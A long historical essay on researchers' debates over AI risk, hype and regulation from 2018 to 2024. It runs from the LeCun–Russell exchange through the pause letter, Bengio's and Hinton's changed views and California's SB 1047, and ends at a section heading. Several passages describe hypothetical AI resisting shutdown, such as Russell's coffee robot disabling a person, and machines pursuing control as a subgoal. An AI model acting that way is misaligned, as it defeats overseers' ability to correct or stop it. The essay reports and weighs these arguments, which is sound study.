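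Michael Jordan, a statistician at Berkeley and one of the most influential researchers in machine learning, argued in his April 2018 essay, *Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*, that society lacked an engineering discipline for systems that combine data from many places to make decisions about people. He began with his wife's pregnancy fourteen years earlier. An ultrasound scan had shown white spots near the baby's heart, and a geneticist told the couple that these raised the risk of Down syndrome to 1 in 20. Jordan found that the statistics behind that figure came from a study that used an older, coarser machine, and he suspected that the new machine was just showing more visual noise. The couple declined a test that carried a small risk of killing the fetus, and had a healthy girl. Other parents that day would have been given the same figure and taken the test. Jordan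 wrote that the idea of a silicon intelligence to rival our own was "enthralling us and frightening us in equal measure" (a passage reprinted in Equitable Growth's *We call them “AI”, but that confuses and distracts us*) and that it drew attention away from building this discipline.

In July 2018 Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon and Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford criticized exaggeration in the field's own papers. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* they complained that researchers presented guesses as explanations, credited new designs for gains that came from tuning, and added equations that impressed more than they clarified. They also objected to words such as "curiosity" and "reading comprehension" for narrow technical results. Papers written this way can contribute to reporters' misunderstandings. Steinhardt had also co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016),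 a research agenda on how learning systems might cause accidents, and evidently saw no conflict between opposing hype and working on risk.

### The Asilomar principles

In January 2017, some months before these essays, the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers to Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met in 2009. The participants discussed a long list of draft principles for AI, and the organizers kept the 23 that at least 90 percent of them supported. Most of the 23 deal with topics such as privacy, shared prosperity and cooperation between laboratories, but the last few are about AI far more capable than any that existed in 2017.

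The principle on "capability caution" states that, because there is no consensus, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Another states that risks from AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", must receive planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact". A third calls for strict controls on systems that improve or copy themselves. More than a thousand AI and robotics researchers eventually signed the principles, including LeCun, Bengio, Russell, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, which Musk, Sam Altman and others had founded in 2015.

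The principles were much bolder than the open letter of 2015, but they still left room for disagreement. A signatory who thought extinction almost impossible could agree to plan for it in proportion to its expected impact, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, and then do very little. But the principles' caution about upper limits on AI capability is hard to reconcile with confident public statements that human-level AI was centuries away. People who wanted to know what the field thought in these years could easily find the principles, but they were much more likely to come across an article meant to calm them.

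### Would a capable machine resist being switched off?

In September 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador gave the public a fuller version of an argument LeCun had been making since 2015. Their Scientific American article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, said that people associate intelligence with a drive to dominate because the two went together in our evolution as primates. They argued that natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but that AI never went through this process, so it has no such instinct and its intelligence can serve whatever goals people give it. They added that intelligence and dominance don't always go together even in animals, since orangutans live mostly alone and female Asian elephants cooperate without a clear hierarchy. They concluded that a sentient AI would not want to take over the world, and they worried more about weapons, unemployment and inequality.

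LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and Russell joined the discussion underneath, which is preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell offered a toy problem in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person nearby may switch the robot off before it returns, and the robot has a button that disables the person. If the coffee is worth 1 and the person intervenes with probability *p*, ignoring the button gives an expected reward of 1 − *p* and pressing it gives 1. Pressing is better however small *p* is, even though nobody gave the robot fear, hatred or an instinct to survive. The example illustrates Bostrom's argument about resisting shutdown, which researchers call instrumental convergence.

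LeCun replied that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build a very powerful machine like that without safeguards in its objective. He wrote that cars without brakes would kill people, but nobody is stupid enough to leave out the brakes. In the toy problem, a safeguard amounts to a penalty *c* for pressing the button. The robot then compares 1 − *c* with 1 − *p*, and leaves the person alone whenever *c* is larger than *p*. LeCun argued that if the safeguard failed, people could add others, attack the machine physically or send a second machine designed only to stop it. Zador added that attacking people is a risky way for a robot to make sure it can fetch coffee, because they would fight back.

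Russell thought that engineers gave machines the wrong objective all the time, and LeCun supplied an example when he wrote that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell answered that Facebook had stopped because clicks were the wrong objective, and that it had pursued them with a system that reached billions of people. He argued that somebody would have to think of the right penalty for every harmful shortcut a machine might find, and that the button was only the obvious one. He wanted machines that were unsure what people value and therefore left alone anything whose value was unclear.

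Bengio tried to mediate. He thought the dispute came down to whether people could handle the gap between what they want and what a machine pursues. It wasn't clear that they could, but it seemed reasonable to expect them to learn. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. Bengio worried that someone greedy for power might release dangerous AI, which would not need to be superintelligent. He also wrote that machines able to defeat human safeguards were "not for tomorrow".

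Nobody in the thread refuted Russell's mathematics, and Russell never argued that safety was impossible. They disagreed mostly about whether engineers and companies would think of the necessary safeguards and could correct a mistake in time. LeCun expected mistakes like those of early aviation, when jetliners lost their wings and manufacturers learned from it. The comparison assumes that people will still be able to learn from a mistake, which Russell doubted. LeCun's claim in the thread was also weaker and less comforting than the one in his article. In *Scientific American* he had argued that an AI wouldn't want to take over, but in the thread he argued that it wouldn't take over if competent people built it with proper safeguards.

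Russell published a book, *Human Compatible*, that October and made his case in The New York Times, where he called the arrival of superhuman machine intelligence "the biggest event in human history" (quoted in The Lowdown Blog, 2019). Mitchell (2019) replied in the same newspaper with *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*. One of Russell's examples was a superintelligent climate controller that restores the old level of carbon dioxide by getting rid of people. She thought such a machine made no sense, since it would be better than people at nearly everything yet lack common sense. She argued that human intelligence can't easily be separated from emotions, desires and a sense of self, and she expected the same of any general intelligence. In her view, a machine's objectives would develop along with its other qualities as it lived in human society, and its social judgment would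 temper them. "I can't prove it," she admitted of the view that intelligence comes only with such human traits.

Mitchell and LeCun were both reassuring, but for contradictory reasons. LeCun was confident because he thought people could write objectives into a machine and rewrite them later. Mitchell believed that nobody could simply insert an objective into a general intelligence, which implies that LeCun's safeguards wouldn't be easy to insert either. But if LeCun was right, only its designers' care would stop a brilliant machine from pursuing a foolish goal. Both also made remarks about timing that have held up poorly. Mitchell wrote that generally intelligent AI would take "many decades, if not centuries", and LeCun said that until someone had the beginnings of a design for intelligent autonomous machines, the debate was like "arguing about the sex of angels".

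### GPT-2 and the charge that a warning was hype

Researchers spent much of 2019 arguing about whether a warning could itself be hype. On 14 February OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, which is a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text. It had 1.5 billion adjustable parameters and had learned from 8 million web pages. It could translate, summarize and answer questions without special training, though not well. On familiar topics it wrote reasonable passages about half the time, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) said that the company would release only a much smaller version, because people might use the full one for fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI called this an experiment and was "not sure that it is the right decision". The announcement carried the names of Sutskever, Dario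 Amodei and Miles Brundage. Brundage had reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2015.

OpenAI had briefed selected journalists in advance, according to The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, and on the day many outlets ran stories about an AI too dangerous to release. Many academics were furious. Anima Anandkumar, of Caltech and the chip company Nvidia, called the decision "Malicious BS", quoted in The Lowdown Blog's *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing* (2019), and accused OpenAI of using its influence to make research more closed. "We're still very far away from the risks," she told Axios in *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*. Sam Bowman of New York University said in the same article that the decision slowed other researchers without making anyone safer in the long run.

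Lipton applied the argument of *Troubling Trends* to GPT-2 in a blog post, which Zeus News copied. He accepted that the researchers might be sincerely worried, and he had thought since 2015 that machine-written text posed some danger to society. But he considered GPT-2 "science-as-usual", an advance that any of dozens of good laboratories might have made within a month or two, so he couldn't see what OpenAI would achieve by withholding it. He also accused the company of habitually promoting immature work by playing up its safety aspects.

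Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, thought his colleagues had overlooked the public's good reason to care more about what a program could do than about whether its algorithm was new. Every layperson he had spoken to was stunned by GPT-2. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) estimated that anyone with about $100,000 could reproduce the model. He thought withholding it would give people a couple of months to prepare, but would also keep it from small organizations that might build defenses, while a foreign government could easily afford its own. He said he did not know whether OpenAI should release it.

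OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages, ending with the full model in November. *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". OpenAI's partners at Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, only slightly higher than the 6.72 for the version half its size. Other partners had shown that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. By then, other organizations had released larger models of their own.

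The critics were largely right that withholding GPT-2 would accomplish little. Anandkumar's judgment that the risks were very far away held up for only a few years, until much better models let anyone produce convincing text cheaply. Lipton's description was also accurate, but it should have worried people more than it did. If dozens of laboratories could produce something like GPT-2 in the ordinary course of their work, the field was advancing quickly. OpenAI's researchers had written in the announcement that they expected further gains just from more computing power and data, and those gains mattered much more than whether they published one model.

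### Bias, surveillance and "Stochastic Parrots"

Anandkumar did think AI could do harm, and that spring she and Bengio were among several dozen researchers who publicly asked Amazon to stop selling face-analysis software to the police. They were defending the work of Joy Buolamwini of MIT. *Gender Shades*, which Buolamwini published in 2018 with Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender, using 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from Africa and Europe. The worst program misclassified 34.7 percent of the darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8 percent of the lighter-skinned men. In a later study Buolamwini and Deborah Raji found similar gaps in Amazon's software, and Amazon disputed their methods. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon suspended police use of its face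 recognition software for a year, and IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition software.

Warnings about present harms suited researchers who disliked hype, because they required no forecasts, the harm could be measured, and the people harmed could describe what had happened to them. These warnings also gave reporters something concrete to write about instead of Terminator scenarios.

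Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender applied the same approach to language models in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which they and their co-authors published in March 2021. A dispute over the paper had already ended Gebru's employment at Google. The paper asked whether language models could be too big. Training them used a lot of energy, and people who would gain little from the models, many of them in poor countries, would suffer most from climate change. The models also learned from more text than anyone could check, and a large collection of text is not necessarily representative. OpenAI, for instance, had chosen GPT-2's training pages from links recommended by Reddit users, and an American survey found that two-thirds of Reddit's users were men and most were under 30. A model trained on such text would repeat its prejudices, and its makers might not know what was in it.

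The 2021 paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" gave language models that name because they stitch together sequences of words according to how often they occurred together in the training data, "without any reference to meaning". People read meaning into the result, as they do with any language. Bender, Gebru and their colleagues feared that readers would trust fluent text that nobody had meant. They cited the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". They recommended that researchers weigh the environmental and financial costs before building a model, and collect and document its data with care.

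This paper counted hype among the harms, because people who overestimate a program will rely on it when they shouldn't. Philosophers still argue about whether language models understand anything, and the answer depends partly on what "understand" means. But the paper also encouraged the view that ever larger models were a research detour that could produce little besides fluency. That view has not held up, since later models write working programs and prove new theorems. The arguments about energy, prejudice and undocumented data never depended on the models having little ability, and some of them became more serious as more people used the models.

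Several critics of hype also called talk of superintelligence a distraction, including Jordan in 2018 and LeCun and Zador in 2019. Their objection depends on attention to one danger reducing attention to another. They offered no evidence that it did, and Bengio campaigned against police face recognition while defending research on the control of future machines. Official accounts of the field nevertheless gave priority to present harms. In September 2021 the Stanford project AI100 published its second report, from a panel led by Michael Littman, who in 2015 had dismissed the enslavement of humanity by machines as science fiction. The dangers the panel included in its chapter on the most pressing dangers of AI were excessive faith in technical solutions, statistical judgments in criminal justice, disinformation, and discrimination in medicine, but not loss of control.

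## 2022 and 2023: language models and the first mass warnings from researchers

In February 2022 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote on Twitter that "it may be that today's large neural networks are slightly conscious". LeCun answered "Nope", and added that consciousness would probably need a kind of architecture that no current network had, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Is AI conscious already?* Al-Sibai's *Researchers Furious Over Claim That AI Is Already Conscious* quotes a Danish computer scientist who said a teapot orbiting between Earth and Mars was more plausible. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, complained that after every such remark it took months to get the conversation back to realistic opportunities and threats. Sutskever had a few defenders, including Andrej Karpathy, another well-known deep learning researcher, who replied "agree", according to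 *The Black Box Awakens*.

That June a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, told the Washington Post that LaMDA, a chatbot he was working on, had become sentient. Google put him on leave for breaking confidentiality and later fired him. Kahn (2022) reported in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'* that almost every prominent researcher on Twitter agreed that Lemoine was wrong. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of deep learning, called the claim "nonsense on stilts". Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, compared Lemoine to a dog that hears a gramophone and thinks its master is inside. David Pfau of DeepMind predicted that people would one day tell incredulous stories about those who "thought language models were intelligent".

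Pfau had gone further than the others, because Lemoine's claim was about feelings, and a machine could be intelligent without having any. Miles Brundage, by then at OpenAI, called the affair a wake-up call about how readily people conflate intelligence with consciousness. He didn't think OpenAI had contributed to the confusion. Emily Bender replied sarcastically that his employer claimed to be approaching "AGI" by building bigger and bigger language models.

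OpenAI released ChatGPT, a language model that anyone could use through a web page, on 30 November 2022, and the much more capable GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Marcus signed a public warning about such systems within weeks, and Brynjolfsson signed another in May. Both warnings were consistent with what they had said about LaMDA, because neither depended on machines being conscious.

### March 2023: the request for a pause

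The first of these warnings was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March that reached the press a week later. The institute's staff wrote it after consulting Bengio, Russell and others. The signatories claimed that AI was "becoming human-competitive at general tasks", and that laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build digital minds that not even their creators could understand or reliably control. They asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose it if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The signatories also asked for new regulators, legal liability for harm, tracking of large computing facilities, and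 watermarks to identify machine-made material.

In 2015 the same institute's open letter had recommended only research, and Hinton, LeCun and Bengio had all signed it. Of the three, only Bengio signed the 2023 letter. The names of LeCun and Xi Jinping appeared on the list for a time, but both signatures were fake, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The genuine signatories included Russell, Bart Selman, Andrew Barto (Sutton's co-author on the reinforcement learning textbook), Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatures on the first day, and there were 27,565 by 5 May. Anyone could sign, so the total is poor evidence of what AI researchers thought.

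It was also unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's staff suggested a limit on the total computation used to train a model. An inspector could check that total before anyone knew what the model could do. The staff replied "That's OK" to people who thought AGI was hype, because existing systems could already mislead consumers and help criminals.

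LeCun and Ng argued against the pause in an online conversation on 7 April. Ng thought laboratories would never agree to stop unless governments forced them, and that it would be terrible policy for governments to halt a technology they did not understand. He also objected that a pause would delay benefits to education and medicine. LeCun wanted governments to regulate products that reach the public and leave research alone. He didn't think anyone yet had a design for a machine of human-level intelligence, so it was too early to work out how to make one safe.

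Ng was right about the companies, none of which announced a pause. Bengio himself had called the hope of slowing them "slim" and had signed mainly to start a public discussion. LeCun's distinction between products and research works well for harms that begin when a company sells something, but it would not help with a system that could do damage during testing.

### The reply from Gebru, Bender and their colleagues

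The signatories opened by claiming that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, and supported this with a list of research that began with "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". Four of that paper's co-authors rejected the letter on 31 March: Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's ethical AI team with Gebru until Google dismissed them both. Their complaint about the citation was fair, because they had attributed the serious risks in their paper to models that people mistake for intelligent.

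Gebru and her co-authors agreed with some recommendations in the letter calling for an AI pause, including watermarks, which they had proposed themselves in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the institute Gebru founded after her time at Google, they wrote that the harms of "so-called AI" were already real and came from the acts of people and corporations. They asked for regulation that would make companies disclose what they do, hold them accountable and prevent exploitation of workers.

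They also objected to the people behind the letter. In a passage that Axbom (2023) quotes, they called the Future of Life Institute "longtermist". Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do now, and the four associated it with dreams of colonizing space and creating trillions of digital people. Margaret Mitchell told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*) that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters, who included Musk's foundation, a major donor. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. Unlike LeCun and Ng, who feared that regulation would go too far, Mitchell and her colleagues wanted a good deal of it, aimed at what companies were already doing.

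### What changed Bengio's mind

Bengio had been one of the calmer voices, and as late as 2019 he thought that machines able to defeat human safeguards were a long way off. On 5 April 2023, in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he explained that he had signed the open letter calling for a pause because of "an unexpected acceleration", and that he probably would not have signed it a year earlier. He thought that machines could now pass for people in conversation, and that commercial competition since ChatGPT had tempted companies to rush and to abandon their habits of openness.

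In that post he wrote that it would be "technically wrong" to claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous. He still worried mainly about what malicious or careless users could do with such tools. He kept his distance from longtermism because risks further in the future are more uncertain and people were already suffering from AI. He described himself as fundamentally optimistic.

By July he was giving the United States Senate a more pessimistic account. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) said he had once thought human-level AI was between a few decades and a century away, but now considered a few years to a couple of decades plausible. He was most worried that it might take less than five years, because governments and scientists would probably need longer than that to prepare.

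Bengio said the method behind the new models was not revolutionary, but combining it with huge amounts of data and computing power had produced a leap in ability that he had not expected. Many of his colleagues were also surprised, though OpenAI's researchers had expected gains of this kind in 2019. Hinton believed that researchers probably had all the necessary ingredients already, whereas Bengio and LeCun thought that machines still lacked important parts of reasoning. Based on his own research, Bengio thought a breakthrough on these might be close.

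Bengio told the senators that loss of control could become possible in as little as a few years. He argued that a machine with almost any goal may conclude that it must not let people switch it off, which is the reasoning behind Russell's coffee robot. Bengio had tried to mediate between Russell and LeCun over that example in 2019, and he now called it "sound and real computer science". LeCun had expected engineers to learn from AI's failures as they had from early jetliners, but Bengio feared that people might get only a few chances with a superhuman machine, because they tend to close a loophole only after something has exploited it.

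Bengio changed his forecast first and his emphasis a few months later. In between, he described the scenarios to many fellow researchers and, as he recalled, told them, "Please give me arguments, convince me that we shouldn't worry." The remark is reprinted in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He put the chance of a catastrophe, often called p(doom), at about 20 percent.

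His proposals had also grown. In April he wanted regulation, more transparency, and eventually treaties like those on nuclear weapons. In July he asked governments to control who could use powerful AI, how capable it could become, and how freely it could act in the world. He asked them to ban powerful systems unless their makers could convincingly show that the systems were safe. He also wanted research spending on the scale of the space program, and secure laboratories under international oversight to develop defenses against rogue AI.

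### What changed Hinton's mind

Hinton announced on 1 May that he had left Google, where he had worked since it bought his company in 2013. He said he left partly because of his age, 75, and partly because he wanted to discuss AI safety without worrying about Google's business. "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that," he told *MIT Technology Review*, in an interview quoted in Taylor (2023), *'The Godfather of A.I.' warns of 'nightmare scenario'*. He added that Google had acted responsibly. In March, while still at Google, he had already told CBS News that it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers*.

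Hinton built neural networks partly to understand brains, and he had long believed that computer models were less powerful than the brain. By his account, he gave up this belief suddenly after seeing what the new language models could do. GPT-4 had far fewer connections than a human brain but held perhaps a thousand times as much knowledge as any person, which suggested to Hinton that the machine's way of learning might be better than the brain's.

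The explanation Hinton gave most often was that digital copies can share what they learn. A neural network stores what it knows in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its units affect one another. Engineers can run the same network on many computers, train each copy on different material, and then pass each copy's changes to all the others. Since the copies are identical, a useful change to one works in the rest. People can't do this because no two brains have the same connections, so a physicist has to spend years teaching someone quantum mechanics. Hinton told the BBC it was as if, whenever one of 10,000 people learned something, all of them automatically knew it. Copies can also outlast the computers they run on. "So we've got immortality, but it's not for us," he said at a conference that month, according to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm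 on AI*.

This is a good argument that digital machines can gather far more knowledge than any person. It is a weaker argument about when they will be more intelligent than people, and Hinton himself said that GPT-4 reasoned less well than people do. He was drawing a new conclusion from a familiar fact, since engineers had been training networks on several processors at once for years.

His forecasts shortened a great deal. In 2015 he had expected human-level AI "no sooner than 2070", at least 55 years away. In 2023 he remembered that estimate a little differently in different interviews, as 20 to 50 years when he spoke to CBS, according to Futurism, and as "30 to 50 years or even longer" in the New York Times interview quoted in DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). His new estimate in March 2023 was 20 years or less. On 3 May he said digital intelligence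 could overtake people within 5 to 20 years, and a few weeks later he told National Public Radio that AGI was "maybe only five years away", according to Musto. His forecast has hardly changed since then. In April 2025 he said AI had developed even faster than he thought, but his range, which PPC Land reports as 4 to 19 years, ends about a year later than the one from May 2023.

His view of the danger changed much less. In 2015 he had already been pessimistic about both misuse and loss of control. In 2023 he still feared bad actors, and named Vladimir Putin. He also still thought people might lose control of the machines. He expected somebody to let them set their own intermediate goals to get more done, and the machines to find that "getting more control is a very good subgoal" because it helps with nearly everything else. He said they could get it by persuasion, having read Machiavelli and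 every novel ever written. His public warning in 2023 was roughly what he had told Bostrom eight years earlier, except that he now expected it to happen within the lifetimes of most people listening.

Hinton proposed much less than Bengio. He told The New York Times that scientists should not scale AI up further until they understood whether they could control it, but he had not signed the pause letter. Two days after that interview appeared, he said that stopping development might be rational but that expecting it was naive, because companies and countries compete. Brown reports that he admitted he had no easy answer. He hoped that countries would cooperate, since a machine takeover would be equally bad for all of them. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Why Geoffrey Hinton is worried about the future of AI* reports that he also urged young researchers to work on keeping AI under control,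 because so many people were busy making it more capable.

### 30 May 2023: a sentence about extinction

Four weeks after Hinton left Google, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center hoped a short text would make it easier to voice such concerns and let researchers see how many of their colleagues shared them. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories on the day of release.

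Hinton and Bengio are the first two signatories listed on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, followed by the heads of three leading AI companies: Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which he co-founded after leaving OpenAI. None of the three appears among the prominent signatories of the pause letter, which had called on their companies to pause some of their work. The new statement made no demand of anyone in particular. Critics argued that such warnings served the companies' interests.

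Some of the other signatories would have been more surprising in 2015. They included Eric Horvitz, who had co-written the AAAI panel's skeptical report in 2009; Peter Norvig, who wrote the field's standard textbook with Russell; Ian Goodfellow, who invented an influential method for generating images; and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu. Sutskever also signed. In July 2023, about seventeen months after colleagues had laughed at his remark about consciousness, he and a colleague at OpenAI publicly warned that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and might lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction".

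The sentence was much blunter than anything so many leading researchers had signed before, but it included no date or probability. Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at about 20 percent, and Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, put it above 80 percent. Someone who put it at 1 percent could also have signed sincerely, since even a 1 percent chance of extinction is alarming. The list of signatories also doesn't show what share of the field agreed. The anonymous surveys of 2022 and 2023 are better evidence of that.

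LeCun did not sign. He called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", a phrase Taylor (2023) put in the headline of *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. In June, LeCun compared asking how to make human-level AI safe to asking in 1930, before anyone had built a turbojet, how to make one safe. He said people would simply not build a design that turned out to be dangerous.

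### The Munk Debate

On 22 June, in a sold-out concert hall in Toronto, Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for the resolution "AI research and development poses an existential threat" (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*, 2023). LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it.

Bengio and LeCun roughly agreed on when human-level AI might arrive, if Bengio's Senate testimony a month later is correct. He listed LeCun among those who now thought it plausible within a few years to a couple of decades. LeCun argued, as he had since 2015, that engineers would give future machines objectives that kept them under human control. Bengio and Tegmark doubted that anybody knew how to do this, and stressed that a single badly designed or badly used system might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

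Melanie Mitchell argued that nobody had scientific grounds for believing that AI could end humanity, and that the stories in which it does were speculation about machines nobody had built. She also thought that such talk drew attention away from harms like disinformation and bias. Her demand for evidence is a strong objection to precise p(doom) estimates, since there are no past cases to calculate them from. It also applies to LeCun's confidence about future machines, which had no better evidence behind it. It is a weaker objection to the resolution, because people who accept only an actual loss of control as evidence will get it too late to use it. Until then, they have to rely on arguments and on the behavior of less capable systems.

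The new models had unsettled some people on Mitchell's side. Her doctoral adviser, Douglas Hofstadter, had doubted for decades that programs like these would come near human thought. That summer he said he found AI "terrifying" and thought about it "practically all the time" (quoted in Matuschak, 2023, *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk*).

Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience supported the resolution and 33 percent opposed it. Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3 percent had changed their opinions by the end. That is presumably the net change, so more people may have switched sides. LeCun and Mitchell won under the organizers' rules because they had gained votes, although nearly two-thirds of the audience still disagreed with them. The resolution didn't specify how likely a threat has to be before it counts, so a person who saw a 2 percent chance of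 extinction could reasonably have voted either way.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Melanie Mitchell's point about attention was by then the most common complaint about the new warnings. The journal *Nature* made it in a June 2023 editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive," its editors wrote, as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, an article critical of the editorial. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, told ABC News that much of the alarm was "more rhetoric than grounded analysis", according to the institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023).

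For years nobody on either side had tested whether concern about one danger reduces concern about the other. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that did, run between February and June 2024 on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about benefits, and a fourth read nothing. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

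On the whole, people who had read about extinction cared no less about immediate harms than people who had read nothing, contrary to what the critics' view implied. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first experiment, they also raised ratings of its ability to cause immediate harms, by 0.18 points. Every group rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought immediate harms more likely.

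One result favored the critics. In the second experiment, participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They measured the same thing again in the third experiment, with 4,800 people, and found no significant effect. They tested dozens of hypotheses across the three experiments, so an isolated result like this is unsurprising.

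These experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the argument, that frightened newspaper readers forget about bias. But they measured what people felt just after reading five headlines, and a reader can worry about everything at once. Legislative committees have limited time and foundations have limited money, and Margaret Mitchell and her colleagues were largely concerned with who sets the priorities of such institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as human, makes the same distinction and cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI overlook documented harms. Nobody has yet measured this displacement in institutions as carefully as Hoes and Gilardi measured it in readers.

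### November 2023: the Bletchley Declaration

The British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Beforehand, more than a hundred trade unions, campaign groups and individuals complained that the organizers had excluded the workers and communities AI already affected, and had concentrated on remote dangers.

The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration on the first day of the summit. They recognized a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, from the most capable AI models, and they named loss of control among the dangers. They also listed bias, privacy and fairness as concerns, but gave less emphasis to these present harms. They did not use the word "extinction" or call for a pause. They agreed to study the risks together, develop policies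 suited to their own circumstances and meet again. They also called on the companies building the most capable models to test them for safety and to be open about their plans for handling the risks.

The summit also led to an international report on the state of the science, which governments could use even if they disagreed about policy. Bengio agreed to chair the report, seven months after explaining why he had signed a letter.

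## 2024 and 2025: open division over risk, law and pace

By 2024 a university researcher risked little by warning that AI might end in catastrophe. Employees of AI companies were less free to speak, and that June some asked for a "right to warn" the public. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes Hinton, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2024, as putting the existential risk at more than 50 percent. He usually said 10 to 20 percent, to allow for the views of less worried colleagues.

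Researchers were able to sign the statements of 2015 and May 2023 together partly because the statements called for little action. A California bill then gave them a specific proposal to disagree about.

### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill early in 2024. It covered AI models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. According to *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024), no known model was that large in August.

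The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in its final text, covered "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. They also included equally serious harm from a model that, with little human supervision, did something that would be a crime if a person did it. This last category is a modest version of the loss of control that Bengio had described to the United States Senate, though the bill did not mention extinction.

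Before training such a model, a company had to secure it against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and publish a plan for testing it. Before releasing the model, the company had to carry out the tests and take reasonable care to prevent critical harms. It could not release a model that still posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. From 2026 an outside auditor would check compliance every year, and the company would have to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's computing cost ($10 million for a model at the $100 million threshold), or up to 30 percent for later violations. The bill also protected employees who reported dangers.

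### The researchers take sides

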